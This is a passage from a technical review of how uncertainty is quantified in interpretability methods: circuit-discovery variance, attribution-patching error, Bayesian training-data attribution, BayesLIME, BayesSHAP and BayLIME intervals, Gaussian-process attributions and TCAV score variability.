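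With a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 100 prompts is still ten standard errors from zero, so a low signal-to-noise ratio on single prompts does not by itself explain why circuits change. Méloux and colleagues point to the selection step, which can turn small changes in scores into different circuits. If two edges near the threshold have true averages of 1.00 and 1.05, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.10, their order will be wrong 36% of the time, so one edge can repeatedly drop out of the circuit even though both clearly have an effect.

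Méloux and colleagues propose the set of bootstrap circuits as a first approximation to a posterior distribution over circuits. An edge that appears in 60 of 100 circuits passed the selection rule in 60% of the resamples, which is not the same as a 60% probability that the edge has an effect. If attribution patching overstates an edge's effect on every prompt, that edge can appear in all 100 circuits, because resampling does not change β.

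The results for GPT-2 small also cast doubt on independent errors. The gradient scores had a higher coefficient of variation than the exact effects, which Méloux and colleagues describe as approximation noise on top of the natural variation. However, they also report that the scores generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, as well as a lower mean. Independent noise would have raised the standard deviation to √(τ² + ω²). The errors must have cancelled part of the variation in the effects, which would happen if the approximation understated large effects. A scaling factor like Kennedy and O'Hagan's would describe this better than additional noise.

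A reader who cares about one particular intervention should not count variation from changing the intervention as error. For example, when Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word representations, the circuits they found depended on the amount of noise. A larger corruption is a different intervention with a different effect.

### Why rephrased prompts give different circuits

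Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of this instability. They attribute part of it to the way the usual method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, weights the gradients. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation a:

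[(a_K − a_0)/K] × Σₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k. An activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next, so Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by the change in its own step:

Σₖ gₖ × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

To test this, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models and the same three tasks, the new weighting gave circuits that were at least as stable as before and not noticeably less faithful to the full model. Some of the resampling variance therefore comes from the scoring method, not the network.

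Variation between phrasings is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts and compared the circuits by template, the fixed sentence pattern that the words fill. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a model can use different circuits for what people consider a single task, and that a complete circuit for the task may be unattainable because the possible templates are unlimited.

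This need not conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. They averaged scores over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over many templates can be stable even if no individual template uses the average circuit. Méloux and colleagues also had no paraphrases for the verb task, which shows the clearest split.

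If templates matter this much, the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence. Let τ_T be the standard deviation of an edge's effect between templates and τ_W the standard deviation within them. With m randomly chosen templates and n prompts in total, spread evenly, the variance of the average is

τ_T²/m + τ_W²/n

Suppose that the mean effect is 1, τ_T is 0.4 and τ_W is 0.3, which together give the overall standard deviation of 0.5 used above. With 1,000 prompts from five templates, the standard error is 0.18. A researcher who treated the prompts as independent would report 0.016, about one-eleventh of the correct value. Adding more prompts from the same five templates would barely reduce the correct standard error.

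Wu and colleagues regard some other variation as harmless. To see how well a circuit reproduces the model on one prompt, researchers commonly use the measure

U = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|

where Q is the change in output between the corrupted and clean prompts. Most prompts from one template had low values, but one reached about 20. The extreme values came mainly from prompts on which Q_model was close to zero, so the division inflated small differences. The unscaled difference, |Q_circuit − Q_model|, tended to be smaller on those same prompts. A noise model for such ratios needs very heavy tails, so it is usually simpler to model the unscaled difference.

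### Errors that differ from component to component

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average absolute error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on the recipient task, 7% to 44% on the year task, and 42% to 69% on factual completion. A single value of c for all uses of attribution patching would therefore be far too large for some tasks and too small for others.

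The direction of the error also varies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found a roughly twofold overstatement, while the scores that Méloux and colleagues measured were generally too low. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head whose effect attribution patching understated by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when exact patching ranked it 7th. A correction learned on one task may therefore shift scores in the wrong direction on another.

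Their reliability score gives each component its own warning. It divides the size of the leading error term by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

A value near 1 means that the curvature of the output could substantially change the estimate's size or reverse its sign. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 estimates from the language model Pythia-410M. Of the flagged estimates, 36% had a relative error above 50%, and these made up 89% of all the estimates with an error that large.

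These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates had a large error (0.40 × 0.36/0.89). A flag raises the probability of a large error from 16% to 36%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3%. A researcher could therefore use a wide noise model for flagged components and a narrow one for the rest, with a small allowance for large errors that the flag misses.

The quadratic term can also move the centre of the noise model, since adding it to the estimate usually reduces the error. But for Pythia-410M on the recipient task, this correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the patches were too large for the quadratic approximation. Splitting each patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

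Zhang and Wang agree with Méloux and colleagues that gradient approximations add errors that exact patching avoids. Méloux and colleagues describe these errors as noise, and Zhang and Wang trace them to curvature. If the errors recur from prompt to prompt, a researcher needs a better approximation or some exact measurements, not just more prompts.

### Noise in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution asks how much a particular training example influenced a model. The intervention removes the example and trains the model again. The effect is the resulting change in the loss, a measure of the model's error, on some test example:

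θ = loss without the training example − loss with it

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. The difference between one run with a training example and one run without it therefore reflects chance as well as the example's effect.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated a trained network as one draw from a posterior distribution over networks, so the influence of a training example also has a distribution. To approximate it, they trained ten networks with each example and ten without it, and kept the last five saved versions of each network, which gave 50 with the example and 50 without it. The networks were small image classifiers, trained on 150 images of handwritten digits in one experiment and 500 photographs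 in another. They used a t-test to check whether the mean influence differed from zero.

With random starting weights, the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When every network started from the same weights and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. The starting weights were therefore the larger source of noise. Larger networks were also noisier. The average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer when only the batches varied. Nguyen and colleagues recommended using attribution only for pairs whose influence can be distinguished from the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

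These average p-values do not give the share of training examples without influence. If no example had any influence, p-values from a valid test would average 0.5 in the long run. An average of 0.692 suggests that the test was too cautious or that the results for different pairs were strongly correlated, as they may well be when many pairs use the same networks. The test is also conventional, despite the Bayesian treatment of the networks. To get the probability that an example has an influence, a researcher would put its mean influence and standard error into the spike-and-slab formula.

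The study is also a clear case of shared error. Three fast gradient-based approximations (influence functions and two gradient-similarity scores) correlated strongly with one another, apart from differences of sign, but their means did not correlate with the effects of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the fast methods capture a small local change to a finished network, whereas retraining changes the whole course of training. For the digits, one of the methods, which compares only the directions of the gradients, was consistent from run to run (average p-value 0.003), even though the retraining effect it was supposed to estimate was not (0.331).

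Whether variation between training runs counts as noise depends on whether the question is about the average influence across runs or the influence on a single run. Suppose the influence varies between runs with a standard deviation twice its mean. With 100 independent pairs of runs, the mean influence would lie five standard errors from zero, so a researcher could be confident about the average, but the influence on any single run would remain very uncertain.

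*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole distribution of outputs over training runs as the target. Its method can find training examples that drastically change the distribution even when its mean stays the same. *f-INE* (2025) shows that three common influence scores vary when the training data are shuffled, and it likewise compares distributions with and without a training example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should define the target separately from the approximation they use to estimate it.

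Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed a later Bayesian method that avoids retraining. They give each training example i a weight βᵢ and consider a distribution over networks w in which the probability is proportional to

exp[−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(w)] × prior(w)

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Differentiating the average of a test loss φ with respect to βᵢ, at βᵢ = 1, gives

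influence = −[E(ℓᵢφ) − E(ℓᵢ)E(φ)] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

If networks that do well on the training example also tend to do well on the test example, giving the training example more weight reduces the test loss. Kreer and colleagues concentrate the distribution over networks around the trained network and estimate the covariance between the two losses by making many small random changes to its weights. They also use the correlation instead of the covariance, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

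They tested the method by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions, and both beat two simpler methods. The method did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned a small language model. It was about five times slower in the image experiments, but about a hundred times faster on the largest language models they timed.

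The resulting score still has both sampling error and bias. Drawing more random changes to the weights reduces the sampling error but does not remove the bias that arises if the sampler explores the distribution badly. The user also has to choose how tightly to concentrate the distribution around the trained network. "Bayesian" here refers to the distribution over networks, not to a probability that the example has an influence.

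Kreer and colleagues also note that their method and EK-FAC often select similar or identical training images as the most influential. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they prove that the leading term of their score is a classical influence function. The retraining experiments are a better test, since retraining does not share the errors of either approximation.

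## What do Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP compute?

Ordinary LIME and SHAP software reports a score for each feature but not how much that score would change with a new set of perturbations. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that put a credible interval around each score. The two methods use the same regression and differ only in how they weight the perturbed inputs.

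### From perturbed inputs to a posterior

Like LIME, BayesLIME runs the bank's model on N altered copies of an application and gives copies closer to the original a larger weight, π(z). A row of ones and zeros, z, describes each copy, with 1 for a feature that keeps the applicant's value and 0 for one that does not. The software treats the output y as a linear function of z plus an error:

y = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

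The coefficients φ are the feature scores. Dividing the error variance by the weight allows the model's output on distant copies to lie further from the line. The priors are

φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ scaled inverse chi-squared(n₀, σ₀²)

The first gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with variance σ². The second is a standard prior for an unknown variance and has the same influence as n₀ earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² to 10⁻⁶, so this prior has almost no effect.

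With these priors, the posterior has an exact formula. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the lists z, P the diagonal matrix of weights and Y the list of outputs. Then

V = (ZᵀPZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = VZᵀPY

s² = [(Y − Zφ̂)ᵀP(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂]/N

If σ² is known, the posterior for the coefficients is N(φ̂, σ²V). Averaging over the unknown σ² gives a Student's t distribution, which is close to normal for 100 or more copies. The 95% credible interval for feature i is then about φ̂ᵢ ± 2s√Vᵢᵢ.

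The centre of this interval is the ordinary LIME score. For a given σ², the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

−[Σ π(z)(y − φ·z)² + Σ φᵢ²]/(2σ²)

The coefficients that maximise the posterior density minimise the expression in square brackets, which is the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. This is ridge regression, and its solution is the ordinary LIME estimate. The posterior is a normal distribution, which peaks at its mean, so the posterior mean equals the ridge estimate. With SHAP's weights, the posterior mean equals the estimate from KernelSHAP, the regression version of SHAP. The Bayesian versions therefore add an interval but leave the score unchanged, provided that they use the same perturbations.

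The prior on the coefficients barely reflects how large effects usually are. For a single feature, the shrinkage factor t²/(t² + e²) becomes Σπz²/(Σπz² + 1). With 100 copies, an average weight of 0.5 and the feature kept in half the copies, the sum is 25 and the factor is 0.96, regardless of the model's outputs. The prior also has no spike at zero, so BayesLIME cannot give the probability that a feature has no effect.

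### How many perturbations are enough?

Slack and colleagues use the posterior variance to estimate how many more copies the software needs. After S initial copies, the additional number is

G = 4s²/(π̄ × [W/q]²) − S

Here π̄ is the average weight, q is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and W is what the paper calls the width of the interval. The 4 appears because a feature kept in half the copies has a variance of 1/4, which makes the posterior variance of each score about 4s²/(π̄N). The formula assumes s² stays near its initial value.

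Suppose that 200 initial copies give s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, and the bank's reviewer asks for W = 0.04. The total required is 0.08/(0.5 × [0.04/1.96]²), or about 384 copies, so the software needs 184 more. With 384 copies, the posterior standard deviation is 0.0204 and the 95% interval extends 0.04 on each side of the score. W is therefore the interval's half-width, and the total width is 0.08. A reviewer who wants a total width of 0.04 should enter 0.02, which requires about 1,537 copies, four times as many.

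In tests on images of the digit 4, the interval widths were close to those requested, presumably because the software measured both in the same way. The number of copies needed varied greatly between images, from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals requested and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones, so a single default number would be too high for some images and too low for others.

### What the interval covers

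The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ from the first section shows which quantity the interval describes. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1 if a copy keeps both features and 0 otherwise. If all copies have equal weight and the line can include a constant, as LIME software usually allows, the best linear fit is

−0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂

This line misses the model's output by 0.25 for each of the four possible copies. With 100 random copies, σ is 0.25 and the standard error of each coefficient is 0.05, so the 95% interval for x₁ is typically about 0.40 to 0.60. With 10,000 copies, it narrows to about 0.49 to 0.51. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, far outside both intervals.

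Only the choice of copies is random in this example. Four runs of the model would give the best line and the effect exactly. The regression treats the misfit between a straight line and a deterministic function as noise. The score varies each time it is estimated because a random sample contains the four combinations in unequal numbers.

If the model is linear, the misfit disappears. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that when the value function is linear, the sampling version of KernelSHAP gives an exact estimate as soon as the sampled combinations are varied enough to determine all the coefficients.

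Slack and colleagues prove that the interval shrinks to zero as the number of perturbations grows, while the estimated error variance approaches the squared misfit of the linear model. They acknowledge that a linear fit may not capture a highly non-linear model. They also expect the Bayesian versions to be vulnerable to known attacks on LIME and SHAP, in which a model detects artificial perturbations and produces different outputs for them. In that case, more perturbations would narrow the interval around a misleading score.

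The software reports the misfit separately, as the probability density of a zero error. For many copies, this is about 0.4/s, or 2.8 when s² = 0.02. It can exceed 1 because it is a density, not the probability that the explanation is correct. The misfit s is a useful warning, but it does not measure the distance between score and effect. In the x₁x₂ example, s is 0.25 and the distance is 0.50. A reviewer could use the posterior standard deviation as the standard error e in the previous section's noise model, but would still have to estimate the systematic error from actual interventions.

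The interval can even be too narrow for the best linear fit. The regression assumes that errors are larger on copies with low weights. If they are about the same size on all copies, the true standard error exceeds the reported one by a factor of

√(average of π²) / (average of π)

If half the copies have weight 0.9 and half have weight 0.1, the factor is 1.28, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the best fit only about 87% of the time.

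BayesSHAP aims at the Shapley values instead of LIME's locally weighted fit. For d features, it gives a copy that keeps |z| of them the weight

π(z) = (d − 1)/[C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features from d. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The weight is infinite when a copy keeps all the features or none. Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP handles those two cases as constraints, which force the line to match the model's output exactly at both ends. With these constraints, a fit over all possible copies gives the exact Shapley values. For x₁x₂ they are again 0.50 each, so a narrow BayesSHAP interval would also exclude the effect of setting x₁ to zero.

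### What the original experiments tested

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals on data about criminal reoffending and credit, images of handwritten digits, and photographs. They calculated 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked how often these contained the "true" scores, which came from the same regression with 10,000 perturbations. BayesLIME's intervals contained them between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%. The intervals therefore usually predict where a score will settle with more sampling, but the test did not measure how often they contain the effect of an intervention.

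Coverage was not very sensitive to the prior on the error variance. On images of the digit 4, it was between 94% and 100% in 24 of 25 settings, but fell to 72% in the other, where the prior had the influence of 100 observations with almost no error.

In a separate test on an artificial function of two variables, scores with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the known coefficients. The function was exactly linear within each quadrant, so this was a favourable case for a linear explanation.

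The paper also proposes focused sampling, which prefers copies for which the regression's prediction is most uncertain. Apart from a factor close to 1, the variance of that prediction is

(zᵀVz + 1)s²

Since s² is the same for every copy, the rule favours combinations of features that the existing sample covers poorly, rather than places where the model is most curved. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed about 300 queries to come within a total distance of 0.1 of the scores based on 10,000 random perturbations, while random sampling needed more than 450.

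Focused sampling probably also explains the reported gain in stability. Slack and colleagues measured stability by the largest change in the scores between an input and its close neighbours, divided by the distance between the inputs. On average, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on the credit data. The Bayesian methods used focused sampling in this comparison. With identical perturbations, they would have returned the same scores as the ordinary methods, so adding intervals cannot explain the gain.

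In the user study, 31 participants tried to recognise handwritten digits after the researchers had masked the highest-scoring features. Masking based on a better explanation should hide more informative parts of the image and cause more mistakes. Participants made errors on 30.7% of images masked with BayesLIME and 25.7% of those masked with LIME (one-tailed p = 0.028). For each of 15 images, the researchers had generated explanations with different numbers of perturbations and picked the best one, using the density at zero error for BayesLIME and a conventional measure of fit for LIME. The study therefore compared two ways of choosing an explanation, and participants did not have to interpret a credible interval. The paper also reports a standard error of 0.003 for each error rate. That would put the difference about 12 standard errors from zero, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value.

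### Coverage without access to the model

Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, tested BayesLIME under harder conditions, where the analyst has only a fixed set of inputs and outputs and cannot query the model again. Their artificial model combined sine, cosine and tangent functions, and the task was to estimate its true gradient at a point. To avoid handicapping BayesLIME, they let it fit polynomial curves as well as straight lines.

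BayesLIME's coverage did not rise above about 80% unless the intervals became impractically wide. Ahn and colleagues' method repeatedly refits the polynomial to random parts of the data near the input and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. It reached higher coverage without such wide intervals.

These results don't contradict the roughly 95% coverage in the original paper. BayesLIME was designed for an analyst who can draw as many perturbations near the input as needed, and its intervals describe the best local fit, not the true gradient. Ahn and colleagues point out this difference in setting and don't claim that their method is better in general. They conclude that methods that rely on model access may be unsuitable without it.

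Their method can also produce a narrow interval around a poor estimate. A straight line fitted to a short piece of a sine wave matches its slope well, but a line fitted to many cycles is nearly horizontal. Enlarging the neighbourhood therefore pulls the estimate towards zero and can also narrow the interval. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues compare the trade-off between coverage and width, and do not promise that a 95% interval will contain the gradient 95% of the time.

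### BayLIME and informative priors

BayesLIME has a deliberately weak prior, whereas the main purpose of *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is to add outside information. The user supplies a prior mean μ₀ for each coefficient and a precision λ, which is the reciprocal of the prior variance. Let α be the precision of the regression error, n the number of perturbed copies, w their weight (assumed equal here) and β̂ the estimate from the copies alone. For one standardised numerical feature, the posterior mean is

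[λ/(λ + αwn)] × μ₀ + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] × β̂

With n = 100 and w = 0.5, the prior has 29% of the weight in the estimate if λ/α is 20, and 80% if it is 200. The experiments used both ratios. BayLIME can also run without outside information, with the prior means set to zero and both precisions fitted to the data. In that form, its consistency was indistinguishable from LIME's.

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency by running each method 200 times on the same input and comparing the feature rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Informative priors raised the agreement considerably, especially with fewer than about 200 copies. The priors also made the scores less sensitive to the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from the input.

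Both gains would occur even with a wrong prior. The prior does not change between runs or with the kernel width, so giving it more weight makes the scores more alike. Suppose LIME's score for a feature averages 0.30 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a user gives BayLIME a prior mean of zero and a weight of 80%. BayLIME's scores will average 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.024. They vary one-fifth as much as LIME's, but if 0.30 was correct, they are far too low. In some of the experiments, agreement between runs fell at first as the number of copies grew, because the new data reduced the weight of the prior, which was identical in every run.

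Other tests in the paper provide some evidence about accuracy. In one, the prior came from GradCAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight regions of an image. Zhao and colleagues removed or inserted features in order of their scores and recorded how the model's output changed. With about 100 to 400 copies, BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and GradCAM. Its advantage over LIME and SHAP shrank as the number of copies grew.

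They also explained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker. The location of the pattern is known, so they could measure its overlap with the highlighted area (the shared area divided by the combined area). The prior came from a backdoor detector called Neural Cleanse. The table shows averages over 500 images.

| Method | Overlap, BadNet attack | Overlap, TrojanAttack |
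|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse alone | 0% | 15.0% |
| LIME | 38.5% | 59.9% |
| BayLIME | 40.6% | 63.7% |

BayLIME's gains over LIME are small and depend on priors that contained relevant information. In a BadNet example, the detector had missed the pattern but marked an area very close to it. Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad" and that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, but they argue that discarding evidence without a sound reason is also unwise. They leave the use of BayLIME's posterior confidence to future work, so their results support the scores more than any probability attached to them.

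### Gaussian processes and other kinds of uncertainty

Gaussian processes are probability distributions over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Researchers use them to represent several kinds of uncertainty about explanations.

Butler and colleagues extend their linear result, described earlier, to Gaussian process models. Integrated Gradients differentiates a function and then integrates the derivative. Both operations preserve the normal distribution, so the attributions also form a Gaussian process with an exact mean and variance. As in the linear case, the variance reflects the limited training data, so perturbing one application more often would not reduce it.

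GP-SHAP, introduced in *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023), does the same for Shapley values. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of model values for different sets of features, so it is normally distributed if those values are jointly normal. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a way to calculate the exact means and covariances of the Shapley values in quadratic time, without sampling subsets, for Gaussian processes that split into separate terms for features and groups of features.

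*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) instead applies a Gaussian process to the explanations of an ordinary classifier. Its method, GPEC, treats each feature's score as an unknown function of the input and predicts it from the explanations of other inputs. The user can include the variance from BayesLIME or BayesSHAP as noise in those explanations.

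GPEC's second source of uncertainty is the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another. The method samples points m and m′ on this surface and assigns them the similarity

exp[−λ × distance along the boundary from m to m′]

where λ is here a setting that controls how fast similarity falls. With λ = 1, two points joined by a straight boundary of length 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds over a length of 3 between the same points, the similarity is only 0.05. GPEC averages these similarities over the parts of the boundary closest to each pair of inputs. Near a winding boundary, neighbouring explanations therefore provide less information, and the reported uncertainty rises.

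Hill and colleagues tested whether this uncertainty reflects the complexity of the classifier. On an artificial example, GPEC's uncertainty was highest where the classifier's boundary was most complex, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's was fairly uniform. When they simplified a classifier of credit applicants by penalising complexity, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.018. After its initial training, GPEC took 13 seconds for 100 images of digits, compared with almost 12 hours for BayesSHAP.

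A high GPEC value means that explanations may change quickly near an input, but the paper does not test whether GPEC intervals contain a true effect at the stated rate. For fixed inputs and settings, the variance formula does not include the observed scores, so it gives the same uncertainty whether neighbouring explanations agree or conflict. The following table compares what each method's uncertainty refers to.

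| Method | Source of uncertainty | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | The finite sample of perturbations | More perturbations |
| BayLIME | The same sample, combined with a prior | More perturbations or a stronger prior |
| Gaussian-process attributions and GP-SHAP | Which function the training data support | More training data |
| GPEC | Explanation noise and how far nearby explanations can be relied on | More explained inputs nearby, or a simpler boundary |

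### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP remain useful for deciding whether to draw more perturbations, but recent work gives little reason to treat their intervals as probabilities about effects. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, finds that the field has no best-practice standard for evaluation. It also reports problems reproducing published work and finds that researchers often choose measures that confirm the benefits they claim.

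Some newer studies start from a more precisely defined target. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the original SHAP paper and the follow-up work it reviews do not provide valid confidence intervals. It develops statistical inference for SHAP under the marginal rule, which fills in missing features without regard to the remaining ones. *LUCID* (2026) calculates credible intervals for local importance from a Bayesian model made of many decision trees. In five artificial settings, it compares its 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals with values known from a formula, which is a stricter test than comparing a method with a longer run of itself.

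The preprint *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studies models that return a probability for each of several options described in text. One of these models is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. Brom reports that, under this rounding, no tested method gives calibrated intervals for the effect of a word.

A regression like the one in BayesSHAP can produce an interval that is too narrow when the model's outputs are rounded. If deleting a word lowers a probability from 0.992 to 0.988, an interface that rounds to two decimals returns 0.99 both times, and the word appears to have no effect. If the interface returns 0.99 for every perturbed text, a constant fits all the outputs exactly, and the interval around zero becomes very narrow. Rounding can change the difference between two outputs by up to 0.01. Repeating the same queries does not reduce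 this error, because the interface rounds the same probability the same way each time.

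## How are the effects of concepts estimated with Bayesian models?

An image has no entry for "striped" that an analyst could switch from yes to no, as the bank's reviewer can with the address entry. The analyst first has to estimate what the concept corresponds to inside the network, and an error in that step carries over into the estimate of the concept's effect.

### What a TCAV score measures

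TCAV scores a concept by the share of a class's images on which a small step along the concept vector v raises the class output. The linear classifier that produces v will find some boundary between any two sets of images, so even a meaningless set gives a vector and a score.

Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, and a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses halves the significance threshold. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it.

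Another test compared the scores with an approximate ground truth. It used four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. How often the captions were wrong varied between networks. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on such pictures shows roughly how much the network uses the image itself. For cabs, accuracy and the score of the image concept stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the scores can track what a network uses, although it comes from only four networks and two classes.

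The score is a proportion of images, not a probability, so it describes how images vary rather than anyone's uncertainty. If "striped" scores 0.9, the zebra output has a positive slope along the concept vector v for 90% of the zebra images, which anyone who has v can confirm by counting. A concept that scores 0.1 can still matter, because it may lower the zebra output on 90% of the images. A concept that strongly raises the output on half the images and strongly lowers it on the other half scores 0.5, which the t-test treats as no relationship.

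A single high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the gradients for all zebra images pointed in the same direction, almost any vector would score 0 or 1, including one learned from random pictures. To calculate the probability that a concept matters, an analyst needs to know how often irrelevant concepts get similar scores. Suppose 30% of the concepts that matter score about 0.9, and 10% of those that don't matter also do. The Bayes factor for such a score is then 3, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 25%.

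With enough runs, an average TCAV score close to 0.5 can be highly significant in a t-test. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The test also uses the same concept pictures in every run, so if all the striped pictures happen to show animals on grass, the concept vector partly represents grass in all 500 runs. Finally, an irrelevant concept doesn't always score 0.5. TCAV counts only positive slopes, so a concept whose slope is zero on every image scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the output on every image.

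### Why a steadier vector can leave the score unstable

A different set of random pictures can move a TCAV score from 0.7 to 0.5, which changes the conclusion from a positive influence to none. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed where this variation comes from. They kept the concept pictures fixed and let the number of random pictures, N, grow. Under mild conditions, the vector learned by logistic regression approaches a limit v*, and its error becomes normally distributed:

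√N (v − v*) → N(0, Ω)

The variance of the vector v therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random pictures reduce it tenfold. The slope on a single image is a weighted sum of the entries of v, so its variance falls at the same rate. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the rate for vectors in experiments with images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text, using 10 to 300 random examples per vector.

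The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in most settings as N grew. In the main image experiment, it fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose slopes are close to zero. A tiny change in v can reverse the sign of such a slope, and TCAV then counts that image as 1 instead of 0. All the images share the same v, so borderline images with similar gradients change together. If they make up 20% of the zebra images, the score can jump by 0.2 between runs, and adding more zebra images of the same kind won't average this out.

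An image stays borderline forever only if its true slope is exactly zero, but the sign of a small slope can take very many random pictures to determine. Suppose an image's true slope is 0.01σ and the estimate has a standard error of σ/√N, where N is the number of random pictures. The estimate has the wrong sign 43% of the time with 300 pictures and 4% of the time with 30,000. Exact zeros are probably rare, so the constant variance in the experiments may partly reflect the limit of 300 examples.

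Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many random pictures as possible in a single run to get a stable vector, for example for steering a model. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

### Replacing the vote with a probability

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead change the vote itself. An image whose slope is barely positive counts as about one half, and only a clearly positive slope counts as nearly 1. If S is the measured slope on an image, its contribution is

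Φ(αS)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier and α sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV, and an α near zero gives every image a vote of one half.

One choice of α turns the vote into a posterior probability. Let μ be the slope that an unlimited supply of pictures would give, and assume that the measured slope follows S | μ ~ N(μ, τ²). With a flat prior on μ, Bayes' rule gives

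μ | S ~ N(S, τ²)

P(μ > 0 | S) = Φ(S/τ)

So α should equal 1/τ. This gives the direction probability that the normal prior gave for the address feature, but without the shrinkage. The standard error τ differs from image to image. Schnoor and colleagues calculate it as τ² = gᵀΣg, where g is the image's gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the concept vector. They then average the votes over all images of the class.

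The table below compares the votes for one image. The last column shows the expected average vote if the analyst splits the same pictures into five batches and trains a separate vector on each.

| Slope, in standard errors | Ordinary TCAV | Posterior probability | Expected average over five batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

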